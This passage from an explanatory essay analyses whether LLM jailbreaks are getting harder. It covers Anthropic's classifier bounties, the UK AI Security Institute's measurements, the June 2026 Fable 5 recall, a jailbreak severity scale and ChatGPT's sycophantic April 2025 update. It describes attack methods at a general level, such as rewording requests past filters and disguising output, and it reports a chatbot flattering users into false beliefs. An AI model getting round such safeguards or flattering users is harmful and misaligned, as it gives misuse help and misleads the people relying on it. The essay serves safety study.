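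The absolute rates are uncertain too. Of the five judge models, one confirmed 20% of the answers and the other four confirmed between 58% and 67%. The judges were given only attempts that the attack program had already marked as successes, so they could reject false successes but not find ones the program had missed. Franco read only a small sample by hand. About a fifth of the confirmed answers opened with something like a refusal or a warning, then supplied the harmful content.

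Franco didn't test the content filters that companies put around their models, which probably make old jailbreaks even less effective. In 2023, Shen and colleagues found that the best of three filters lowered the average success rate by only 9 percentage points. More recent tests of known jailbreaks, with filters on both requests and answers, suggest that almost every technique can be detected by at least one filter. But no company runs every filter, and stricter filters block more harmless requests. Known techniques are also easier to stop than adaptive attacks, as Nasr and colleagues showed with filters for prompt injection.

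### Fewer easy jailbreaks, no end of new ones

Incrementalists can point to a large improvement. In early 2023, an average published jailbreak got GPT-3.5 to answer about half of the questions on illegal activity. By 2026, similar templates worked less than once in 500 attempts on the two models Franco tested. The questions and grading differed, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but those differences seem unlikely to explain such a large drop. Old attacks have mostly stopped working and have stayed that way through several generations of models. The typical participant in 2023 shared one prompt and left, and someone like that would now rarely succeed by copying a prompt from a forum.

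Sceptics can reply that attackers are still finding new variants, having moved from fixed prompts to persuasion and automated search, as one would expect from the two causes that Wei and colleagues proposed. The protection against casual users may not last. Franco's attacks needed only publicly available software and an open-weight model running on local hardware, with no human expert. As such tools become easier to use, amateurs will be able to run attacks that adapt to each refusal.

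So far, the sceptics have the stronger argument about refusal training on its own. But a success rate of 5% to 9% for an automated search doesn't show whether attackers are having to work harder over time. To measure that, researchers would need to run the same attackers against each successive model, with the same budget, requests and judges. They would also need to add new attackers in every round, in case the first ones had run out of ideas. The most useful measure would be the effort behind each success, such as the number of attempts, the amount of computing or the hours a skilled tester needs to find a universal jailbreak. Including harmless requests in the tests would show whether the model was simply refusing more.

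If incrementalists are right, the effort needed to jailbreak a model should rise with each release, even for techniques invented after its training ended. Sceptics would expect it to stay flat for those techniques and rise only for older ones. As a modest first step, Franco suggests attacking Fable 5 again with the newer attacking model. That would show how much of Fable 5.1's apparent decline came from the attacker, but Franco hasn't yet done it.

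## Classifiers that guard against biological misuse

Researchers have come closest to measuring how much effort attackers need when the attackers seek help with biological and chemical weapons, a subject AI companies guard more heavily than most. Making such a weapon takes many steps, and a novice can't tell a right answer from a wrong one. The main worry is therefore a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets reliable answers to most of the forbidden questions in a subject.

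The information used to make a bioweapon is also used to make antidotes and vaccines, as Dawn Bloxwich of Google DeepMind points out in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), so a developer can't simply block all of it. The large companies therefore combine filters with programmes that vet users before giving them access to advanced capabilities.

### Written rules and two filters

Anthropic calls its filters Constitutional Classifiers. As Sharma, Tong and colleagues explain in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), building them begins with a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what the model may and may not help with. The rules on chemical weapons, for example, allow the model to explain high-school chemistry but not to help anyone acquire restricted chemicals.

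Next, a language model without safety training generates requests and answers of both kinds. Software translates and rewords these examples and applies known jailbreak techniques to some of them. The model also generates new attacks. Anthropic adds a large amount of harmless text, then trains two classifiers, both language models, on the whole collection.

The input classifier reads a request before the chatbot answers. The output classifier reads the answer as the chatbot produces it and, after every word or part of a word, estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. When the estimate passes a set threshold, the system cuts the answer off. The system can't take back text the user has already seen, so the classifier has to predict whether the rest of the answer will be harmful.

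These classifiers are a broader patch than the ones OpenAI applied to DAN. Instructions for a weapon look similar whichever jailbreak produced them, so the output classifier often doesn't need to recognise the jailbreak. When a new danger appears, Anthropic can add a rule and generate new training examples.

### Thousands of hours of attacks

Anthropic tested a prototype classifier system by offering bounties of up to $15,000 for jailbreaks. About 183 people actively tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90% range roughly 3,200 to 7,400). None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model gave. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, which made it useless as a product.

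Many of the best-scoring participants had in effect reward-hacked the automated grader rather than beaten the classifiers. The grader gave points for each expected piece of information, so very long answers collected points through sheer volume. Sharma and colleagues think many of these answers were much less useful than an unguarded model's.

Anthropic then built a version that needed less computation, with smaller classifiers and a longer list of permitted subjects, and tested it on chemical weapons. Automated attacks succeeded 86% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone and less than 5% with the classifiers. On 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, though the increase was more noticeable for chemistry questions. They increased computation by 23.7%. These good results come from a fixed set of attacks, and the bounty hunters hadn't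 tried to beat this version.

In February 2025 Anthropic put a guarded version of Claude online for a week and challenged the public to get through eight levels of questions. The company reported that four people passed all eight, and that one of them had a universal jailbreak.

A partial jailbreak may help an attacker less than it seems to. The most successful bounty hunter got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step of a ten-step process, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Sharma and colleagues use a similar model to argue that the classifiers could greatly reduce the risk from long processes. They call the model illustrative, and it assumes that the steps are independent. An attacker who fails at one step can also try again with a different jailbreak.

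### The 2026 successor

Neither of the two filters read the whole conversation. The output classifier checked answers without the questions, so an attacker could have the model disguise its answer so that it looked harmless on its own. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic found this weakness and redesigned the system.

Two attacks that got past the old filters lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a set of hard science questions from 74% to 49% and 32%, so the attacker would have been getting help from a much less capable model. The gap between the two scores worried Cunningham and colleagues because it suggests that attackers could find methods that weaken the model less.

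The first repair was an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the question. It was harder to fool but took 50% more compute to run than the old pair of classifiers. To reduce the compute, Anthropic added a small classifier that checks every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones, about a tenth of the traffic, to a larger classifier.

The final version replaces the small classifier with a linear probe. While a language model writes, it produces long lists of internal numbers called activations. The probe takes a weighted sum of them and converts it into a probability of harm:

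p = σ(W·ψ + b)

Here ψ is the activations, W and b are values learned in training, and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a full classifier, and the system then takes a weighted average of the two scores, with slightly more weight on the probe's. Combining filters helps only if they miss different attacks, and the probe's errors overlapped less with the classifier's than two classifiers' errors did with each other.

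Anthropic ran a bounty on each version, this time with eight questions. A "high-risk vulnerability" is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Rate per million attempts | Ordinary traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate filters | 13 | 695,000 | 19 | 0.073% | 100 |
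| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier, then large | 5 | 569,000 | 9 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Probe, then classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 5 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The last column is the most encouraging for incrementalists. The final version takes less than a twentieth as much compute to run as the two filters and refuses about one request in 2,000, so Anthropic didn't gain the extra protection by making Claude less useful.

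The evidence that protection improved is weaker, because the counts are small. At the old system's rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, but one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Anthropic also changed the questions, the payments and the guarded model between some of the rounds.

The time spent attacking each system shows a similar pattern. Four participants found jailbreaks that got the two-filter system to answer every question at half detail, after an average of 27 hours each. One participant did so with the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. Nobody did so with the final version in an estimated 1,736 hours.

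A system can still be vulnerable when a bounty programme finds no flaws. No bounty hunter found a universal jailbreak for the third system in the table, but Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and a lot of effort. This is the newcomer effect that Brady and colleagues saw in software testing.

### From ten minutes to seven hours

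The best-known outside measurement comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has studied more than 30 advanced AI systems. In December 2025, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the first system and over 7 hours on the second, about 40 times as long. AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested.

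The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* described this comparison as a "roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations. That claim is too strong because AISI didn't name the two systems or say that one company made both, and it found that companies differ widely at any one time.

The ratio also rests on only two measurements, so chance could have changed it a lot. If a search for a jailbreak were equally likely to succeed in any minute, one search time would be a poor estimate of the average, and a measured ratio of 42 would fit any true ratio from about 2 to about 800 (a 90% range). Real searches aren't pure luck, so this exaggerates the uncertainty. Still, it suggests that the improvement was real but that the figure of 40 is unreliable.

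The two times also measure different tasks, because the expert looked up and applied a publicly known attack on the first system but had to invent one on the second. The 10 minutes exclude the time someone else spent inventing the public attack, which accounts for part of the 40-fold difference. Forcing attackers to invent an attack is still useful, because a novice who can copy one may be unable to devise one. But if someone publishes the new jailbreak, then until the developer patches it, the next attacker may need only minutes.

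Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, calls attack time "a pretty rough metric". In the conference talk *State of Jailbreaks*, he adds that over two years his team came up with more sophisticated attacks every time defenders made progress. If so, the hours understate how much harder the second system was to attack, because the team had become more practised.

Later measurements don't extend the series neatly. In May 2026, The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that Davies's team had needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest model, GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* says the model was released with the company's "strongest set of safeguards to date". According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the jailbreak worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI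 updated its safeguards several times in response, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking the final version. Penligent, a software vendor summarising OpenAI's documentation, says AISI also found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing before GPT-5.6's launch.

The seven-hour result for biology and the later six-hour result for hacking don't show a decline, because the subjects differ. Companies had put most of their early effort into biology, so the six-hour result may even show that defences against hacking were catching up. The biological defences still had limits in December 2026, when iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reported a finding by the security company Gray Swan that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure.

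### When attackers' hours get cheaper

In February 2026, AISI announced that it had automated the search for universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The number of hours experts need to find a jailbreak is therefore harder to interpret as a measure of progress.

The time needed to break a system is roughly H = D/P, where H is the number of hours, D is the difficulty of the system and P is how much an attacker gets done in an hour. Suppose an expert needs seven hours to break a system and then gets a tool that makes them ten times as fast. The next break takes 42 minutes if the system hasn't changed, or 84 minutes if the developer has made it twice as hard to break. Anyone who saw only the drop from seven hours to 84 minutes would wrongly conclude that the defence had got worse.

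So a record in hours is a poor measure both of whether systems are getting harder to break and of how well they protect people today. Running the same attackers against old and new systems would hold P fixed and show whether systems are getting harder to break. To measure how well a system protects people today, researchers need the best current attackers, and a fall in H then means weaker protection, whatever caused it. If attackers double their productivity every year, a developer has to double D every year just to keep H constant.

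Counting human hours also leaves out automated work. The New York Times reports that after a chatbot refused a question about a bioweapon, AISI staff used a program to send it thousands of prompts until it answered. The staff may have spent very little time on this.

One alternative is to estimate how much money an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. FAR.AI, a research non-profit, did this with a toolkit it built to combine known jailbreak techniques automatically. The results, in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), cover chemical, biological and cyber attacks, among others. Grok 4.5 cost $58 to break across every subject tested, and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimates that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

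A cost in dollars includes the machines' work and can be compared across companies. But the figures apply to one toolkit used by a low-effort attacker, and FAR.AI held some attacks back. Skilled attackers found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks on some models. The price will also fall as computing gets cheaper, so in the long run dollars have the same problem as hours. Even $14,000 isn't much for an organised group, which would pay it only once because a universal jailbreak can be reused until the developer patches it.

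The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed a way to rate jailbreaks. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the draft scores each one from 0 to 3 on how much it adds to an attacker's abilities, how widely it applies, and how easy it is to deploy and to discover. Developers could use the ratings to decide what to patch first. But the score for added abilities depends on what attackers can already do without the jailbreak, which changes as freely available tools improve, so a fall in average scores over several years wouldn't prove that models had become safer.

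Automation also makes an attacker conspicuous. In the bounty on Anthropic's final system, finding one high-risk vulnerability took about 198,000 attempts. Companies monitor accounts for suspicious behaviour, so an attacker who sent that many forbidden requests to a public chatbot would risk losing the account long before succeeding.

### Strong in one place, weak in others

A single model's protection can vary widely by subject. Davies describes a model that took his team about five hours to jailbreak on biological misuse and about 10 minutes on other kinds of harm. Protection also varies by developer, with the latest models from different companies taking anywhere from about 30 minutes to five hours to jailbreak.

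AISI attributes these differences mostly to how much effort and money a company puts into its defences. A classifier trained to catch requests about biological weapons does not catch requests about fraud. Subjects with few harmless uses are also easier to guard, because a strict filter on them inconveniences fewer people.

More capable models were only slightly more robust. AISI compared models' scores on a science test with their resistance to attacks collected in a public competition, and found that differences in capability accounted for about a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). The attacks covered many kinds of harm, so we can infer little from this about biology in particular, but the result is evidence against the hope that models will become hard to jailbreak just by getting smarter. A more capable model can even be easier to attack if the attacker can write to it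 in a language or code that a weaker classifier doesn't understand.

This is a mixed result for incrementalism. The gains in biology came from many small engineering improvements rather than a breakthrough, as incrementalists would expect. But these gains don't automatically extend to other subjects or companies, and someone who wants help with a weapon can first try the capable model with the weakest safeguards.

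### Models that nobody can patch

Sometimes the weakest model is one that its developer no longer controls. When a company releases an open-weight model, anyone can download it and run it on their own computers. AISI says users can cheaply remove the model's trained refusals and switch off any classifiers that came with it. If someone finds a jailbreak, the developer can fix the next release but can't change the copies people already have.

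One defence is to remove dangerous material from the data before pre-training, so that the model never learns it. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) tested this on models that work with proteins. The filtering was effective and left the models' other abilities largely intact, but its effect didn't necessarily last if someone trained the model further to recover the dangerous abilities.

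The cost of building a model with any given ability also falls quickly, so an ability that companies guard today will eventually be available in a model without working safeguards. AISI argues that strong defences on the best models are still worthwhile because they delay this. It uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when defenders know about or anticipate a dangerous ability and when malicious people can make practical use of it.

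The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's 2026 estimate that open-weight models trail the best closed ones in hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. If the gap in biology is similar, classifiers on closed models would delay misuse by months rather than years.

How useful those months are depends on what governments and companies do with them. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. The research organisation RAND recommends several other layers of protection, including screening for the materials that go into a weapon. A supplier who screens orders can stop a dangerous purchase whether the buyer got the instructions from a jailbroken chatbot,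 an open-weight model or a textbook.

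## The recall and repair of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

A company that runs a model on its own servers can still patch or withdraw it, and Anthropic did both with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. It withdrew the model three days after release, when the US government responded to one reported jailbreak with export controls, and restored it nearly three weeks later with a retrained filter. The jailbreak concerned computer security, where the same request may come from someone protecting a program or someone planning to break into it.

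### Released on Tuesday, gone by Friday night

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small group of organisations that use it to defend software. Fable 5 went to everyone, with filters to prevent access to Mythos's hacking abilities. Requests that a filter blocks go to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. Anthropic had doubled the number of people working on these safeguards in the month before launch, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

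The first claim of a jailbreak came almost at once. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots of Fable 5 discussing hacking and explosives. Anthropic replied that Pliny had only coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, which leaves the separate classifiers working. It also said that some of the answers hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only public information. The two sides disagreed partly about what counts as a jailbreak. Anthropic counts an attack as one only if it gets past the core safeguards and gives real help with something dangerous.

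Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found that when they reworded a request for routine security work, Fable 5 did work that its filter would normally have blocked. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon then called government officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June, and that at least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. On Friday, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company said the government then phoned at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both versions down.

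The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. It barred all foreign nationals from using either model, wherever they lived, including those who worked at Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone, and Fable 5 was unavailable by about 10 p.m.

Anthropic published its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) the same day. The company complained that the letter contained no details of the security concern and argued that a narrow jailbreak shouldn't be grounds for recalling a product. Anthropic wrote that applying that standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments" by the leading companies.

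### A filter that blocks too much on purpose

Whether Amazon's finding was dangerous depends on where Anthropic had drawn the line. It divides computer security into four categories.

| Category | Examples | What Anthropic wants Fable 5's filter to do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block all of it |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a client's defences by breaking in, finding flaws that other available models can't | Block it until Anthropic can tell who is asking |
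| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large share |
| Benign use | Debugging, repairing simple or known flaws | Allow it, apart from occasional mistakes |

The blocking in the third row is deliberate. Anthropic calls it a safety margin, and a request has to look very clearly safe to get through.

Suppose a classifier gives each request a danger score from 0 to 100, and every harmful request scores at least 60. Someone then finds a rewording that lowers any score by 15 points. If the classifier blocks requests that score 50 or more, the rewording works on any request that originally scored below 65, including some harmful ones. If it blocks at 30, the rewording works only on requests that originally scored below 45, all of which are harmless. But the stricter classifier also blocks harmless requests scoring between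 30 and 50 from people who aren't trying to get around it. A rewording that lowered scores by 50 points would still get some harmful requests past the stricter classifier.

Anthropic made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It sorts jailbreaks into three kinds by how far they reach. A minor jailbreak gets responses to requests in the margin, or to ambiguous requests slightly beyond it, but not the behaviour the filter exists to stop. A narrow harmful jailbreak gets one specific kind of dangerous help, and a universal jailbreak gets a whole class of it. On 30 June, Anthropic judged that every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by then was minor.

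The margin can solve Ross Anderson's problem, in which the defender of a program with a million bugs can't find the one his attacker has found. The defender doesn't need to find it if most bugs give the attacker nothing useful. This works only if the classifier ranks requests roughly correctly, which is hard in security. The same request, such as to look for flaws in a piece of code, can belong in either the second or the third row of the table, depending on whether other models could also have found those flaws.

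Anthropic built the margin on the assumption that some jailbreaks will always get through. The company writes that it is "probably impossible" to make any AI model fully robust to them. In its statement of 12 June, it went further and said that someone would likely find universal jailbreaks eventually. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* cites a formal argument by Apostol Vassilev of NIST that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every possible prompt. Vassilev reached this result by extending Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI filters.

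A proof that some jailbreak always exists matters less to the dispute over incrementalism than it may seem, because it doesn't establish how long the jailbreak takes to find or how much harm it does. Airlines haven't eliminated deaths either, but their safety record still converges toward that goal.

### How serious was the breach?

Officials gave several reasons for the order, mostly through unnamed sources. The main one was that the bypass gave access to dangerous hacking abilities. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic disputed this but did not persuade them. An official told Axios that the administration did not consider other companies' models national security threats because none exceeded the level set by Mythos.

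Officials also objected to Anthropic's conduct. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), one official complains that the company knew a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem. A source close to Anthropic denied this. A senior official told Politico, as IAPP reported, that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours".

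There may have been another reason, unrelated to the jailbreak. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said officials suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House hadn't raised this in their talks about the jailbreak.

Anthropic argued in its defence that the rewording had got nothing out of Fable 5 that people couldn't get elsewhere. When it gave the same tasks to other models, many weaker ones, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw, but all eight models Anthropic tried could do that too, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5.

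Katie Moussouris, who founded Luta Security and set up Microsoft's first bug bounties, read Amazon's paper at Anthropic's request. She told The Atlantic, in a passage reproduced by Willison (2026), that Anthropic wasn't paying her. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Turning the model's output into working test scripts took several more manual steps. She considered this ordinary defensive work, not a bypass. She wrote that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed", because any fix would make the model worse at repairing software.

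A model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could use the same process to look for weaknesses, as Kahn (2026) points out in Fortune. But he also notes that the process did not unlock Mythos's most powerful ability, finding several flaws and chaining them into a complete attack without help. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, partly because other models could do similar reviews.

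The public evidence favors Anthropic and Moussouris in the dispute over what Amazon found. But the tests on weaker models, which used publicly known and planted flaws, don't rule out that the rewording unlocked Fable 5's full abilities. If many models can find such flaws easily, Fable 5 would have looked no better than Haiku even with those abilities unlocked. Ruling this out would require trying the rewording on code whose flaws only a Mythos-class model can find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no Mythos-class abilities, but it also ran the published comparison itself.

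A developer that is right about a flaw can still be wrong to keep selling the product while others check. *The Once And Future Fable #3*, published by thezvi, takes roughly this position, holding that there was no jailbreak but that Anthropic should still have taken the model down.

Aviation regulators also ground aircraft, but they have investigators who work for neither the airline nor the manufacturer. Here the main evidence was an unpublished paper by an investor in the company, and Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read it.

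### The patch and its price

Anthropic maintained that the finding was harmless but patched it anyway. It worked with the government to train a new classifier to recognise the behaviour described in Amazon's report. On 26 June, officials let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. They lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that the output in the remaining cases isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, tested the old and new safeguards. Anthropic says they agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".

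The 99% figure covers only one known technique. Like the results that Nasr and colleagues overturned, it is weak evidence about attacks adapted to the defence. An attacker can also try the known technique repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, a hundred attempts would succeed at least once 63% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and Anthropic's monitoring might flag an attacker after that many blocked requests.

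0DIN, a company that pays researchers for jailbreaks, claimed it had eleven for Fable 5 before the suspension. It uses such findings to sell its services, and we can't tell from the count alone whether any of them got past the safety margin. Still, at least one group outside Anthropic was keeping a list of jailbreaks that the new classifier wasn't trained on.

The patch also made Fable 5 less useful for routine coding and debugging, where Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often. Anthropic did not publish the size of the increase. For a programmer who sends 200 requests a day, an increase of half a percentage point would mean one more interruption daily. The Decoder notes that users had already complained about the restrictions at launch. Resilient Cyber gives a first-hand example, in which the system handed a search for research on jailbreaks from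 Fable 5 to Opus 4.8.

Anthropic's biological filters became cheaper to run and refused fewer harmless requests as they improved. This patch instead made the model less useful in order to protect against a rewording that the company considered harmless. That was probably a reasonable tradeoff for getting the model back on sale, but the episode is weak evidence that patching made anyone safer.

### Scoring a jailbreak

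Part of the trouble in June was that Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to describe how bad a jailbreak was. In July, Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it had been working on with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

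A jailbreak gets a score on each of four axes:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. If this is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0.
- **Breadth** is the number of different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill an attacker who knows the technique needs to turn it into a working attack.
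- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A published one gets full marks.

The sum of the scores determines a provisional level. Reviewers can raise this level, for instance if the jailbreak has produced an unknown flaw in widely used software, but they cannot lower it.

Anthropic illustrates the first axis with Log4Shell, a flaw in a logging tool that many Java programs contain. If a jailbroken model had found Log4Shell in December 2021, when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have been severe, because it would have given the attacker a way into systems all over the world that nobody knew to protect. The same discovery by a jailbroken model today would rate only CJS-0, because every scanner detects Log4Shell and the capability gain is therefore zero.

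Software engineers rate flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. NIST gave Log4Shell a 10 (Beraud, 2024). The base score doesn't fall when scanners become able to detect a flaw, because it describes what an attacker could do to a system that still has it. By contrast, CJS rates what a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, so its levels, like the Frontier Model Forum's ratings, can fall even when nothing has been repaired.

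Two decades of experience with CVSS also suggest how people might misuse such a scale. According to Resilient Cyber, American federal agencies long set repair deadlines by CVSS scores, which don't reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether the affected system is exposed. The government has since replaced that approach. CJS similarly doesn't account for what the jailbroken model has access to. The same jailbreak is much more dangerous in an agent that controls a company's servers than in a customer-service chatbot.

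If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's finding would score CJS-0 or close to it. Sceptics may question the scale because Anthropic drew it up just after losing its best product over that finding. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* agrees that the jailbreak was minor at most, but also describes Anthropic as trying to write the industry's rules. The draft scale lists the lack of a near-term fix as a reason to raise a score, so if Moussouris is right that the behaviour can't be fixed, reviewers would have had grounds to rate the finding higher.

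Other companies have taken up the idea through the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google DeepMind. In the Forum's framework, capability gain determines both the minimum and maximum overall rating. According to Tom's Hardware, the Forum invited comments until 21 December and advised against relying on the framework in the meantime.

### What Anthropic later allowed

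When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne, a website where researchers report security flaws, to collect reports of jailbreaks that unlock hacking abilities. This was a change for the industry. *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")* (2026), a post on the Spanish security blog El lado del mal, points out that OpenAI's equivalent programme for ChatGPT still excluded jailbreaks.

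Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 at the end of June, and FAR.AI's automated toolkit later failed to find one. For Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, which does not rule out less serious ones.

Unlike Fable 5, Fable 5.1 lets anyone look for vulnerabilities in source code, as Claude Opus 5 already did. Two months earlier, Anthropic had retrained a classifier to stop users from getting this kind of work by rewording their requests. Anthropic kept a wide safety margin around more dangerous work because Fable 5.1 is better at hacking than Fable 5.

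In a passage Kelly quotes, Anthropic told users of Claude Code, its programming tool, to expect about 60% fewer interruptions per session than under Fable 5's previous safeguards. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard’* describes this as a 60% reduction in false positives, which isn't quite the same thing, because some of the drop may come from Anthropic permitting requests it used to block and some from a more accurate classifier. The system card claims fewer mistaken blocks than Fable 5 made at launch, but more than Opus 5 makes.

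Anthropic also narrowed the margin for biology, so that Fable 5's filter would block far fewer harmless questions. In both subjects, the developer loosened the safeguards under pressure from legitimate users. If a later model allows something that Fable 5 blocked, testers will need to check whether an attacker has bypassed the filter or Anthropic has loosened it.

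## Flattery in ChatGPT: the withdrawn update of April 2025 and later models

Chatbots learn sycophancy largely from human ratings, without any attacker. Perez and colleagues (2022) found that language models tended to repeat users' mistakes, and Sharma and colleagues (2023), the Anthropic team behind the test with 266 misconceptions, investigated the cause. El País Uruguay's *Cuando la IA te da siempre la razón* describes some of their results. Five chatbots commented more favourably on the same argument when the user claimed to like it, and less favourably when the user claimed to dislike it. People comparing answers were more likely to prefer one that matched the user's opinion, and sometimes chose a persuasive, flattering answer over a correct one.

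Anthropic says it began testing for sycophancy in 2022. OpenAI had no such tests in its launch process in April 2025, when it released the version of GPT-4o that it had to withdraw.

### The update of 25 April 2025

OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models on a mixture of reward signals for whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. In the April update it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the changes together weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

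Suppose training compares two answers to someone with a bad business plan. The main signal gives the honest answer 8 points and the flattering one 6, while users' clicks give the honest answer 5 and the flattering one 9. If clicks count for 30% of the total, the honest answer wins by 7.1 to 6.9. If they count for 40%, the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.8. The real weights aren't public, but a modest change can reverse what the model learns even if the main signal scores the honest answer higher.

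OpenAI then tested the model on fixed sets of questions about mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. The tests that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small group of users and comparing their clicks, preferences and usage with those of other users. The small group seemed to like the model, but this is weak evidence of quality because a model trained to get thumbs-up ratings will do well on a test that counts them.

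The only warning came from the experienced staff whom OpenAI asks to chat with each new model before launch. Some of them reported that this one "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, though staff had been discussing the risk for some time. OpenAI launched the model because the user data were good, and later called this the wrong decision. The programmer Simon Willison thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake in the episode was trusting automated tests and A/B results over its testers' impressions.

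The update reached all users on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

ChatGPT was still sycophantic after OpenAI withdrew the update. In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter, asked it about pi, which his eight-year-old son was studying. He spent the next three weeks convinced that he and the chatbot had made a discovery with implications for world security. Whenever he doubted the discovery, ChatGPT produced new arguments for it, El País Uruguay reports. His belief began to weaken when he checked the claims with Google's chatbot, Gemini.

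OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback. The company promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and to let them choose among several personalities. In its second account, it said it would also change its launch process by testing every new model for sycophancy, letting volunteers try some models early, announcing even small updates, and blocking launches over bad behaviour even when A/B results looked good. Airline crashes are investigated by outside bodies, but OpenAI investigated itself and decided which findings to publish.

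### Lower scores on the companies' own tests

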